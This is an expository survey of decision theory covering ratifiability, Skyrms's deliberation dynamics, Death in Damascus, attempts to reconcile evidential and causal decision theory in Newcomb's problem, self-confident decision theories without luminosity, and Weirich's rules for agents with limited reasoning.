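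Jeffrey hoped that EDT would give the causal theorist's answer this way. He had to separate the decision from the act, so that an agent who has decided to one-box can still compare taking one box with taking both. Taking both comes out $1,000 ahead on the assumption that, once the agent knows the decision, the act gives no further evidence about the forecast.

That assumption can fail when agents slip. In the nervous quirk case, the predictor forecasts whichever act the agent's nerves pull towards, and the pull overrides 1 percent of the choices that go against it. An agent who decides to one-box but ends up taking both boxes can be sure that the pull was towards both, and so that the opaque box is empty. Given the decision to one-box, EDT therefore values one-boxing at about $503,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. Given the decision to two-box, it values one-boxing at $1,000,000, because only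 a pull towards one box could have caused it, and two-boxing at about $498,000. One-boxing has the higher value in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

Weirich and William Harper instead combined Jeffrey's ratifiability test with CDT's formula. Their version still selects two-boxing when the agent might fail to carry out their choice, because taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the agent believes about the opaque box. Joyce argued in 2007 that the reasons for caring about ratifiability are themselves causal, so Jeffrey's test does not yield a purely evidential theory even where it gives the right answer.

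### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Ratifiability compares what the agent would believe after each possible decision, but it does not describe how the agent reaches one. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled that process as a loop. The agent starts with a credence that they will take each option. These credences affect their beliefs about the forecast, and therefore the expected utility of each option. When the agent sees which option looks better, they become more confident that they will take it. This is new evidence about the forecast, so the loop begins again.

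Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, notes that a perfectly rational agent would not need this process. Such an agent would see every consequence of their beliefs and desires at once, so they would already have the credences that the process ends with. Less than perfect agents have to reach those credences by reasoning.

The model needs a rule for how far each round of thought moves the credences. One of Skyrms's rules adapts a formula that the mathematician John Nash used in game theory. First take the average expected utility of the options, weighted by the agent's current credences in them. An option's gain is the amount by which its own expected utility exceeds this average, or zero if it does not. Then

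new Cr(A) = (k × Cr(A) + gain of A) / (k + total of all gains)

where k is a constant that stands for the agent's caution. The larger k is, the less each round changes the credences.

Under CDT, two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If c is the agent's credence in one-boxing, the average value of the two options, weighted by the agent's credences, is $1,000c below the value of two-boxing. Two-boxing therefore has a gain of 1,000c and one-boxing has none, so the new credence in one-boxing is kc / (k + 1,000c), or c / (1 + c) when k is 1,000. The table shows how this credence changes for an agent who begins undecided and faces a predictor with 90 percent accuracy.

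| Round | Credence in one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 1/3 | $366,667 | $367,667 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $300,000 | $301,000 |
| 3 | 1/5 | $260,000 | $261,000 |
| Limit | 0 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

After n rounds the credence is 1/(n + 2), which approaches zero but takes 99 rounds to fall below 1 percent. The constant k affects how fast the credence approaches zero, but not the limit. With k set at 1, a less cautious agent's credence would fall from 1/2 to 1/1,002 in a single round.

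The agent's expected payoff falls steadily during deliberation, ending $400,000 lower than it started. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) uses the established term "decision dependence" for the way an option's causal value can vary with the agent's credence in taking it. Here, as in Fusco's formulation of a reliable predictor, growing confidence in one act is assumed not to weaken the agent's trust in the predictor. Stopping deliberation early would leave the agent expecting more money without changing what is in the box, although a one-boxer might see the falling figures as a reason to stop while they are high.

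### Death in Damascus

In a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory, a man in Damascus knows that Death is coming for him at midnight. He can stay or travel to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death looks for him in the wrong city. Death is good at predicting where he will be. Once the man decides on either city, he has reason to think that Death will be there and that he should have chosen the other, so neither option is ratifiable.

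Here Skyrms's loop does not lead to a definite choice. Suppose Death's forecast is right 90 percent of the time, survival has a utility of 1,000 and death zero, and k is still 1,000. A man who starts 90 percent sure that he will stay is 82 percent sure that Death will be in Damascus, so travelling has an expected utility of 820 and staying only 180. His credence in travelling rises from 0.1 to 0.43, then to 0.46 and 0.48, and approaches one half. At one half, both options have an expected utility of 500, so he has no reason to shift his credence in either direction. If he had started 90 percent sure that he would go to Aleppo, his credence in travelling would have approached one half from above.

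An even split of credences does not determine where the man should go. If he can toss a coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee, tossing it is ratifiable and gives him an even chance of survival. Without a coin, it is less clear what the split means. Schwarz suggests that Skyrms's model describes only what the man should believe about his choice at the end of deliberation, and does not give him a special intention that a chance process in his head then turns into an act.

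Whatever the man does, he can expect to wish he had done the other thing. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions, and he counts regret against an option. In his theory, deliberation can end in a mixture of options. Joyce accepts a similar account of deliberation but denies that regret makes the resulting act irrational. He holds that an agent should maximise causal expected utility given all the available evidence about what their acts would cause, even when every act will bring regret.

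Arntzenius also uses regret against EDT in Newcomb's problem. His example has smaller prizes, with $10 or nothing in box A and $1 in box B. Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later someone will open the boxes she asked for. Before then, she sees what is in the boxes, when she is no longer quite sure what she typed. Under EDT, the expected value of taking only A is $9 before she looks, and that of taking both is $2. After she looks, taking both is worth a dollar more than taking only A, whatever she has seen. She can foresee this change of mind before she types. CDT favours taking both at each stage, so it involves no such reversal.

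A committed one-boxer can reply that Mary will probably have $10 in her hand while she regrets losing $1. The reply has some force as a point about who ends up better off, but it is still odd for Mary to follow a rule when she knows that any further information she might get would turn her against it.

The maxim is harder to follow in Damascus, because the man will regret any single act he chooses. Joyce's view at least leaves him something rational to do. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, also argues that Arntzenius's proposal relies in many such cases on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Others, including Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood, reject both accounts because they think deliberation ought to settle on an option.

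### Whether deliberation leads EDT to two-boxing

Skyrms's loop also works with EDT's values. If the probability of the million stays fixed at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, the expected value of one-boxing is always $799,000 higher. Starting again from even odds with k at 1,000, one round of the Nash rule reduces the agent's credence in two-boxing to 1 in 801.

But Eells's defence implies that the gap between these conditional credences, 0.9 and 0.1, should shrink as agents learn what they believe and want, because their choice should then give them less evidence about the forecast. Skyrms tested this idea in 1982 by letting the gap shrink to zero as the agent approaches certainty about either act. The result counted against Eells's defence. Suppose the gap is 3.2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the credence in two-boxing, so that it is 0.8 when the agent is undecided. With the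 standard prizes, EDT favours two-boxing only when the gap is below 0.001, which in this example means the agent must be within about one chance in 3,200 of being certain what they will do.

An undecided agent therefore drifts towards one-boxing until they are about 99.97 percent sure of it. At that point the options have equal expected utility and deliberation stops. If the agent became any surer of one-boxing, two-boxing would have higher expected utility and they would drift back. Skyrms described someone in this state as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Two-boxing is also a stable end point, but only agents who begin more than 99.97 percent sure of it reach it.

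Eells replied in 1984 with a dynamic version of his defence. He kept the shrinking gap but dropped Skyrms's assumption that credence always moves towards the option with the higher current expected utility. He added that agents differ in how urgently they want to reach a decision, and that an agent who feels this urgency will avoid indecision late in deliberation. He argued that, with this addition, evidential deliberation leads to two-boxing.

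Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of EDT. Whether someone dithers or rushes depends on their temperament, which the theory's credences and utilities leave out, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would favour two-boxing. The figures above suggest a reason for this doubt, since an impatient agent who is 99.97 percent sure of one-boxing could end the indecision most easily by one-boxing.

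Huttegger's own 2023 model keeps Skyrms's assumption about which way credence moves but changes the one about the gap between the two conditional credences. Skyrms let the gap close only as the agent became certain of an act. Huttegger sees no reason to identify the end of deliberation with certainty, and lets the gap close as the agent goes on thinking, whichever option they are leaning towards. Once the two conditional credences are equal, they stay equal. Under these assumptions, and if nothing else influences the process, EDT deliberation always ends in two-boxing.

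The agent's credence in one-boxing may rise before it falls. Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves in each round, and the agent again starts undecided and revises by the Nash rule with k at 1,000. For ten rounds EDT favours one-boxing, and the agent becomes 99.94 percent sure they will do it. By then the gap has fallen below 0.001, so EDT favours two-boxing. The credence in one-boxing drops to 82 percent in the next round, then to 55 and 38 percent, and keeps falling towards zero.

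Huttegger's model differs most clearly from Skyrms's at the turning point, where both options have the same expected utility. Skyrms's agent takes this as a sign that there is nothing more to learn. Huttegger asks why a sophisticated agent would stop deliberating while its choice is still evidence about the forecast and more reflection might change the comparison. In his model, a slight further narrowing of the gap is enough to restart deliberation.

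This is a good answer to Skyrms, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the gap closes. That assumption is close to what Eells set out to prove, that self-knowledge removes the evidence a choice gives. Huttegger has shown that an agent who gains this self-knowledge by deliberating can come to two-box even after leaning heavily toward one-boxing. He grants that deliberation does not always produce new information and may be unable to uncover some of what matters.

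The most important case is a predictor who knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does. However long the agent examines their beliefs and desires, they can still expect the predictor to know something they don't. Under EDT with the standard prizes, two-boxing wins only if the probability of getting the million given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by less than 0.001. If that difference levels off at 0.01, one-boxing stays $9,000 ahead, and further thought won't change the agent's preference.

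Problems like Death in Damascus are a further test of Huttegger's model, since no act in them is ratifiable. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends the model to these problems and finds that the approach needs more work to fully reconcile evidential and causal decision theory.

### When deliberation stops early

Real deliberation takes time and effort, and people often have to act before they finish. In Newcomb's problem, stopping early changes how much an agent who follows CDT expects to win, but not what they do. Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 in every row of the table, so the agent takes both boxes whenever they stop, even if they stop before the first round.

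When neither option dominates, CDT's recommendation can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each one. In a case from Andy Egan, a woman is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 80 percent would shoot, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. In Joyce's version, a hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0. She first estimates the value of shooting as 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10, or 2, so CDT seems to recommend shooting. But once she sees that she favours shooting, she should become more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. If she were sure she would shoot, her credence in the lesion would be two thirds and shooting would be worth about −17.

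Joyce argues that the woman should not act on her first estimate. He compares her to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the face-down card she already has, though nothing prevents her from looking. He holds that an agent should act on their current expected utilities only if these reflect all the freely available evidence about what the acts would cause. If the woman keeps thinking, Joyce argues, she ends up indifferent between shooting and holding fire when her credence in the lesion reaches 25 percent. If the link between shooting and the lesion stays fixed, she will then be about 32 percent confident that she will shoot, up from 24 percent at the start.

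Looking at a card takes the player almost no effort, but working through rounds of self-prediction may take a good deal. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) sets a less demanding standard. According to Huttegger, it allows a rational agent to stop deliberating when time, effort or other constraints require it. By that standard, the woman could rationally shoot if she had time for only one calculation, even though another minute of deliberation would have left her indifferent.

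Under EDT, the choice in Newcomb's problem can depend on when the agent stops deliberating. In the example where the gap halves in each round, an agent who acts on EDT's values after five rounds takes one box, and an agent who acts after fifteen takes both. They may have started with the same beliefs and desires and made no mistakes. If Eells is right that EDT really recommends two-boxing, the first agent stopped deliberating too early to reach that recommendation.

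An agent may not know in advance how long they will deliberate. If the predictor does know, perhaps from having watched the agent make other decisions, then the agent's patience is another hidden factor that affects both the prediction and the choice. One-boxing would be evidence that the agent stopped early, and therefore that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. The agent's uncertainty about when they will stop can thus keep the probability that the box is full higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Patient agents were expected to come to favor two-boxing only because this difference would disappear.

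## Deciding when unsure of one's own beliefs, desires and options

Eells and Huttegger both try to bring EDT into line with CDT by having agents learn more about themselves. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, change the theory instead. They argue that a decision theory can use facts about an agent's credences, utilities and options even if the agent doesn't know them. If they are right, EDT can sometimes recommend two-boxing to an agent who lacks the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires.

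### Why self-knowledge has limits

A condition is luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. Feeling cold seems to be an example. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that even feeling cold is not luminous, and that almost nothing is. *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013) sets out his argument. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends so closely to whether she feels cold that if she is in a position to know she feels cold, she knows it. She notices no change from one millisecond to the next.

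1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn, so by step 1 she knows it, and by step 2 she feels cold a millisecond later.
4. Repeating this for every millisecond of the morning, she feels cold at noon, which is false.

Williamson keeps step 2 and gives up luminosity. He accepts step 2 because he holds that a belief isn't knowledge if the person could easily have held it when it was false. Srinivasan adds the assumption about human psychology that someone who believes she feels cold could easily have gone on believing it just after the feeling stopped.

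Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that Williamson's argument works only if people's beliefs about a feeling can diverge radically from the feeling even after ideal reflection, which no defender of luminosity would accept. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that Berker's principle covers only people who have done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold, so it leaves out snap judgments. They also don't need a claim as strong as Williamson's conclusion. They need only some agents who are uncertain of their credences, utilities or options, and such agents are easy to find. Nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. People who think they want to lose weight more than they want a snack are surprised to find themselves eating another cookie.

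EDT and CDT don't require agents to be certain of their credences, utilities or available acts, so they still give recommendations to agents who are unsure of these. Such an agent may be unable to work out what the theory recommends. Isaacs and Levinstein think a worse problem is that the recommendation is sometimes wrong.

### A bet that has to lose

In the first example, Jane's credence that it will rain is one half. She can take a bet that wins her $2 if it stays dry and loses her $1 if it rains. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents, so she takes it, but it rains and she loses. This is bad luck, since someone with the same credences, utilities and options would have won on a dry day.

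In the second example, Jane's credence in rain is again one half, but she is unsure of this and gives even odds that it is some other number. She is offered a bet that pays her $2 if her credence in rain is not one half and loses her $1 if it is. The expected value is again 50 cents, so she accepts if she maximises expected utility. This time she is bound to lose, because her credence in rain is one half in every possible world where she has her actual credences.

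Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that maximising expected utility conflicts with a principle they call Anti-Futility, on which a rational agent will not choose A over B if, given the agent's actual decision situation, A must turn out worse. The principle resembles dominance reasoning but is stronger, because it excludes states in which the agent has different credences. Dominance rules out an option only if it does worse in every state, including those.

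A certain loss does not obviously make a bet irrational for a nonideal agent. Someone with ten seconds to think might bet, at good odds, that 181 is not a factor of 82,717. They too are bound to lose, because the arithmetic could not have been different, but few people would call them irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein can still distinguish Jane's case, because a decision theory already uses her credence in rain to evaluate her other bets. A rule that ignores this credence when evaluating a bet about the credence itself wastes available information.

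### Self-confident theories

Their remedy is to evaluate acts only across the worlds in which the agent's decision situation is what it actually is. Let D be a full description of the agent's actual credences, utilities and available acts. For Jane, D includes the fact that her credence in rain is one half. With Lewis's dependency hypotheses as the states for CDT, the revised formulas are

Self-confident EDT: expected utility of A = Σ Cr(S | A & D) × u(A & S)

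Self-confident CDT: expected utility of A = Σ Cr(K | D) × u(A & K)

The agent doesn't have to believe D or even think it likely, although the formulas only work if the agent's credence in it is above zero. Given D, Jane's credence in rain is certain to be one half, so the second bet is worth −$1 and she should refuse it at any odds. She should also be willing to pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if her credence in rain is one half. The self-confident theories give the same answers as the standard ones on questions that she regards as independent of her state of mind.

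Isaacs and Levinstein use an example to explain how a decision rule can use facts that the agent doesn't know. They imagine someone building a robot, Hal, who will always be unsure of his own credences. The builder can't remove this uncertainty but can choose the function that maps Hal's credences, utilities and options to an act. Since Hal's actual credences are an input, the function can take them as given even though he is unsure what they are.

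Some philosophers would deny that such an agent is possible. On their view, credences and utilities only represent an agent's preferences, so anyone who will bet on a proposition at any odds counts as certain of it. Jane, who refuses the second bet at any odds, would then be certain of her own credence. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that inferring credences from bets in this way assumes the standard theory. They also adapt a theorem of Joyce's that starts from both an agent's preferences and their judgments of what is more likely. In their version, the agent can judge that they might have other credences even though their preferences give that possibility no weight. The reply succeeds if confidence is more than a readiness to bet.

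### Losing 25 cents in every world

The second bet was about a single number, so Jane might have been unlucky in what she was asked to bet on. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore describe a pair of bets on which she loses whatever her credences are. Her credence in rain is either 0.6 ("high") or 0.4 ("low"). She thinks these are equally likely, and that which one she has is unrelated to the weather. Each bet costs 25 cents. One pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high.

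| | Rain, high | Rain, low | Dry, high | Dry, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, if her credence is high | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability, if her credence is low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bet on rain and low | loses 25¢ | declines | loses 25¢ | declines |
| Bet on dry and high | declines | loses 25¢ | declines | loses 25¢ |
| Total | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ |

If her credence is high, she values the bet on "rain and low" at 30 cents and buys it, but it can't pay because her credence is not low. She values the other bet at 20 cents and declines it. If her credence is low, she makes the opposite mistake.

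A self-confident Jane would buy the bets that the ordinary Jane declines. Given that her credence is high, the probability of "rain and low" is zero and that of "dry and high" is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. She therefore buys only the bet on "dry and high", paying 25 cents for a bet worth 40 cents to her. If her credence is low, she buys only the bet on "rain and low" and also expects to gain 15 cents.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Usually the bets guarantee a loss to anyone who buys them all. Here the bookmaker makes Jane the same two offers in every world, and she loses because of how her choice between them varies with her credences. Isaacs and Levinstein report that ordinary expected utility maximisers can be exploited in this way if they do not trust themselves, in a specific sense. When Jane's credence is low, she thinks that even if it were high, the chance of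 rain would still be 0.4. She considers her own opinion no better a guide to the weather than a stranger's. That can be a sensible attitude for someone who doesn't know how she forms her opinions, so it seems harsh to answer that Jane ought to trust herself more.

### Good's theorem and its limits

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility should never expect to do worse by getting free information before choosing. Suppose that exactly one of several propositions E is true. Under Good's assumptions,

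Σ Cr(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max EU(A)

The left side is the value of choosing the best act for whichever E is true, averaged over the possibilities. The right side is the value of the best single act chosen without that information. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the inequality holds even if nobody learns anything. It compares two sets of credences for making the choice and favours those conditional on the true E. Since exactly one description of the agent's decision situation is true, these descriptions can serve as the propositions E.

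Jane's second bet illustrates this. By her ordinary credences, accepting is worth 50 cents. If she could choose by her credences conditional on the truth about herself, she would decline when her credence in rain was one half, and accept and win $2 when it was not. She thinks these two cases are equally likely, so she values choosing this way at $1.

Isaacs and Levinstein note in a footnote that the theorem applies only to the credences an agent has now. It does not show that the agent should expect self-confidence to be beneficial no matter what credences they turn out to have. Suppose a woman, who is either calm or anxious, must bet $1 at even odds for or against rain. When calm, she thinks that rain is 80 percent likely if she is calm and 90 percent likely if she is anxious. When anxious, she thinks the two moods equally likely, and thinks that rain is 80 percent likely if she is calm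 but only 40 percent likely if she is anxious. The standard theory has her bet on rain in both moods. Self-confidence has her bet against rain when she is anxious, which by her calm opinion is usually a mistake. The same difficulty affects the argument from Hal, because a builder who disagrees with Hal's conditional credences may not want him to act on them.

In other cases, self-confidence corrects opinions that would otherwise be useless. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes credences that always favour the wrong answer. There are two possible worlds, and in each the agent is 80 percent confident of being in the other. An agent who bets on these credences always loses. But because the credences differ between the worlds, a full description of them reveals which world is actual, so a self-confident agent always wins.

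Good's theorem also assumes that the states are independent of the acts. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken the agent's response to this offer into account. EDT advises against looking, because someone who looks will two-box whatever they see, so looking is a sign that the box is empty.

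An agent who follows CDT may also turn down free information. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent can take a black box or a white box, and can first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that they would not. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. Without looking, they would take the white box, worth $1 on average. If they looked, they would become confident that the predictor had foreseen it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by their present estimate.

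Isaacs and Levinstein accept that the theorem gives no guarantee in such cases, but they still prefer the conditional credences. By any standard measure, agents should expect credences conditional on a truth to be at least as accurate as the ones they have. If EDT or CDT favours using the less accurate credences, Isaacs and Levinstein count this against the theory. They are right about accuracy, but a committed one-boxer can deny that accuracy settles how to choose. If the predictor rewards people who act on less accurate credences, those people may make more money, which is what the one-boxer cares about in Newcomb's problem.

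### Finding the answer by cases

Isaacs and Levinstein give two cases in which a self-confident theory is easier to follow than a standard one, even though it relies on facts that the agent may not know.

The first is Egan's Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live with psychopaths than die. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, he is also unsure how much he really wants psychopaths dead. Suppose his actual utilities are 10 for their deaths, −100 for his own death and 0 for leaving the button alone, and his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05. Pressing then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 under CDT, so CDT recommends it. Paul can't tell that CDT recommends pressing, because he doesn't know his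 own utilities.

Now suppose he thinks that anyone with those utilities has a 40 percent chance of being a psychopath. Self-confident CDT uses this figure, so the value of pressing is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100, or −34. Paul can't do this calculation either, but even without knowing his own preference, he can work out that self-confident CDT recommends against pressing. If he prefers psychopaths dead, that preference makes it too likely that he is one, and if he prefers them alive, he has no reason to press.

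The argument depends on the preference itself being evidence that someone is a psychopath. In Egan's tyrant case, the lesion gives people the nerve to shoot. If it does not affect what they believe or want, D is no evidence about it, and shooting still has a value of 2 on the first estimate under self-confident CDT. The woman would need Joyce's kind of deliberation to change her mind. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the Psychopath Button has many versions and that philosophers disagree about all of them. Arif Ahmed has argued that pressing is sometimes rational. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that CDT always recommends pressing, so one version in which pressing is wrong is enough to refute it. Joyce would dispute this, since on his account CDT requires Paul to take the evidence of his own inclination into account before he acts.

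The second case is Gibbard and Harper's Medical Newcomb Problem. Susan believes that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because an underlying condition tends to cause both. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, someone offers her a Camel. She doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros, and accepting would be evidence that she prefers Camels. She is confident that one of these preferences is correlated with the condition, but unsure which one she believes it is. In fact, she prefers Camels and believes that people who do are at higher risk. Under EDT, she should therefore refuse, but she can't tell that EDT implies this.

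Self-confident EDT treats Susan's actual preference as fixed. Suppose she thinks that people who prefer Camels have a 30 percent risk of cancer and people who prefer Marlboros a 10 percent risk. Her own risk is then 30 percent if she prefers Camels and 10 percent if she prefers Marlboros, whether or not she accepts this cigarette. Smoking is better in both cases, so she can conclude that self-confident EDT recommends it. The tickle defence uses the same reasoning but requires Susan to feel the tickle.

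### Self-confidence and the two boxes

Isaacs and Levinstein do not apply their theory to the original Newcomb's problem, but the definition implies an answer. Suppose the predictor bases the forecast only on the agent's credences, utilities and options. D then includes everything about the agent that influenced the forecast. Given D, the million is equally probable whichever option the agent takes, so self-confident EDT recommends two-boxing.

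Suppose trait T from the earlier example is a pattern of beliefs and desires, and the agent gives even odds to having it. Standard EDT then recommends one-boxing. But D either includes T or rules it out. If the agent has T, self-confident EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000. If not, the values are $0 and $1,000. Two-boxing is better either way, so the agent can reason by cases, as Susan does, without a credence of 0.99989 in their own type or any opinion about it.

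The result changes if T lies outside the decision situation. Suppose T is a tendency to follow EDT, as in Horwich's objection to Eells, and an agent's beliefs and desires are no evidence of whether the agent has it.

| What T is | Cr(million given one-boxing and D) | Cr(million given two-boxing and D) | Self-confident EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires that the agent has | 1 | 1 | two-boxing |
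| Beliefs and desires that the agent lacks | 0 | 0 | two-boxing |
| A tendency to follow EDT | 0.9 | 0.1 | one-boxing |

One could try to extend D to cover the agent's decision rule. Isaacs and Levinstein mention in passing that a self-confident agent would bet on the rule, but they leave it out of their formal definition. Including it would remove the correlation in the last row. But credences, utilities, options and a decision rule together may determine the choice. For an agent who is sure never to slip, any other choice would then have zero probability given D, and so no defined value. The original definition has the same problem if the agent is already certain which rule they follow.

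An impulse, or a habit of stopping deliberation early, is also outside D unless it is reflected in the agent's beliefs and desires. The nervous quirk is harder to classify. If an option is something the agent could actually carry out, a pull strong enough to override a choice removes one of the options. Given that both options are available, the agent does what they choose. The pull doesn't influence that choice, so the correlation disappears. If the options are only attempts to take one box or two, the pull can't be inferred from D, and one-boxing still comes out $9,000 ahead. Isaacs and Levinstein leave open what counts as an available act.

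Self-confident CDT recommends two-boxing in all these cases, since conditioning on D leaves its $1,000 advantage unchanged.

### Whether the theory can guide anyone

A decision theory is supposed to guide people, and Frank Jackson argued in 1991 that guidance has to be "a story from the inside of an agent". Self-confident theories appear to fail this test badly. A self-confident agent will bet her life, to win a nickel, that she is in exactly the decision situation she is in. She may fully expect to die and have no idea why she is accepting the bet.

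Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories have the same fault. Suppose a woman is confident that it will rain tomorrow but very unsure how confident she is. Under the standard theory, she should take a bet on rain at even odds, because her credence is above one half. But she can't be guided by this recommendation, since she doesn't know her credence. Williamson (2008), in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized*, generalises the point about cold mornings to probabilities and argues that people can always know whether they are complying with a rule only if the rule is trivial.

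Uncertainty about options also raises a difficulty for the standard theory. Suppose John sees $100 on the sidewalk, bends down to get it, puts his back out and spends three days in hospital. He was never able to pick up the money. Under the standard theory, he should take the best act actually available, whatever he believes about his options, and he can't hedge by reaching four-fifths of the way down for $80. Under a self-confident theory, what the available options reveal also matters. Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C but thinks he can choose only A or B. He also thinks A is better if those are the only options, but B is better if C is available too. He should choose B under the self-confident theory, but the standard theory may require him to choose A.

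These examples show that no theory can offer perfect guidance, but some offer more than others. A woman whose credence in rain is 0.65, but who can tell only that it is between 0.6 and 0.7, will get nearly every ordinary bet on the weather right under the standard theory. If the bet is that her credence is exactly 0.65, self-confidence requires her to accept it at any odds, but she can't tell from her rough sense of it that she should. Isaacs and Levinstein use "following a theory" to mean only doing what it recommends, for whatever reason. Hal can follow a self-confident theory in that sense because someone has built him to. But a person can't decide to respond to a credence she is unable to detect, so self-confidence is more convincing as a standard for evaluating decisions than as a procedure for making them.

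Isaacs and Levinstein also consider why a theory should have agents act as if they were sure of their true decision situation, but not of their true height or of everything that is true. They answer that decision theory already works with credences, utilities and options, but not with height. They would not object to a theory that used height if someone could build an agent whose acts responded to its height. The boundary therefore depends partly on what one allows a decision theory to use, which a critic may find arbitrary.

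The objection about guidance is weaker in Newcomb's problem, because agents who know that the predictor reads only their beliefs, desires and options can reason by cases to work out what self-confident EDT recommends. But they are unlikely to know this for certain. Suppose an agent has some credence that the predictor instead uses a hidden factor that makes the million 90 percent likely given one-boxing and 10 percent likely given two-boxing, whatever D is. If that credence is above one in 800, and the agent's choice would not change it, self-confident EDT recommends one-boxing again.

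## Rules for agents with limited reasoning

Self-confident theories evaluate agents by facts that the agents may be unable to detect about themselves. Weirich and Pollock start instead from what someone with limited time, memory and skill can reasonably be expected to do. Weirich keeps the principle of maximising utility and adjusts it for each of these limits. Pollock thinks the principle is mistaken for real agents and replaces much of it. Both still defend causal decision theory.

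### Removing one idealisation at a time

Weirich begins with an agent who knows exactly what world each option would produce and can evaluate every world without effort. For this agent, a rational choice is an option whose world has the highest utility. If the agent is not fully informed, each option might produce any of several worlds, so its utility is the average of those worlds' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Weirich keeps the principle of maximising utility but generalises the account of an option's utility.

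Next, Weirich limits how many considerations the agent can process without effort. Comparing whole worlds is wasteful for such an agent, because most of what happens in them will happen whatever the agent does. The agent can instead compare just the options' consequences. An option's consequences are the events that would occur if the agent took it and that some other option would prevent. Weirich's example is John, who cares only about being healthy and being wise. John will be wise whatever he does, but he will be healthy only if he exercises. His wisdom adds the same value to both options, so he can leave it out and compare health with ill health. Weirich shows that this shortcut ranks options in the same order as the full comparison, provided that the values of the things the agent basically cares about can be added together.

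Weirich assumes CDT, under which the shortcut makes Newcomb's problem very easy. The agent's choice cannot produce or prevent the million, so the agent can leave it out and compare gaining nothing by one-boxing with gaining $1,000 by two-boxing, even with no idea how likely the million is. The shortcut is unavailable under EDT because the probability of the million differs between the options.

*Utility maximization generalized* (Weirich 2008) extends the principle of utility maximization to agents whose probabilities and utilities are incomplete. One natural way to handle the gaps is to permit any option that is best on at least one reasonable way of filling them. Suppose an agent can say only that the predictor's accuracy is between 0.45 and 0.9. EDT's threshold of 0.5005 falls inside this range, so under this rule EDT permits either choice. CDT still permits only two-boxing, which it ranks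 $1,000 ahead however the agent fills the gap.

Real agents may also have inconsistent preferences, a problem for theories that infer credences from preferences. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, a doctoral dissertation from Berkeley, starts with comparative judgments instead. If a man is indifferent between betting on sun and betting on rain, he thinks they are equally likely. If nothing else can happen, his credence in each is one half. The dissertation shows that with minimal constraints, this method can determine all of an agent's credences even if many of their preferences are irrational.

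### When more thought is not worth its cost

Deliberation takes time that the agent could use for something else. Suppose a woman is choosing between two phone contracts, A and B. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A would save her $20 and a 20 percent chance that B would save her $30. A is therefore better by $10 on average. She could find out which contract is cheaper by checking her old bills for an hour, but she values the hour at $20.

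| | Expected saving from checking | Cost of checking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stakes | 0.2 × $30 = $6 | $20 | −$14 |
| Stakes ten times higher | 0.2 × $300 = $60 | $20 | +$40 |

Checking helps only if it makes her switch to B, so at the original stakes she should take A without looking at the bills. A will be the worse contract one time in five, but her decision is still reasonable.

She could ask whether even this small calculation was worth making, then whether that question was worth asking, and so on. Weirich can avoid this regress because his principle is a standard for evaluating decisions. Her choice can meet that standard even if she never calculates the value of checking, as long as stopping was in fact reasonable given what she believed and what her time was worth.

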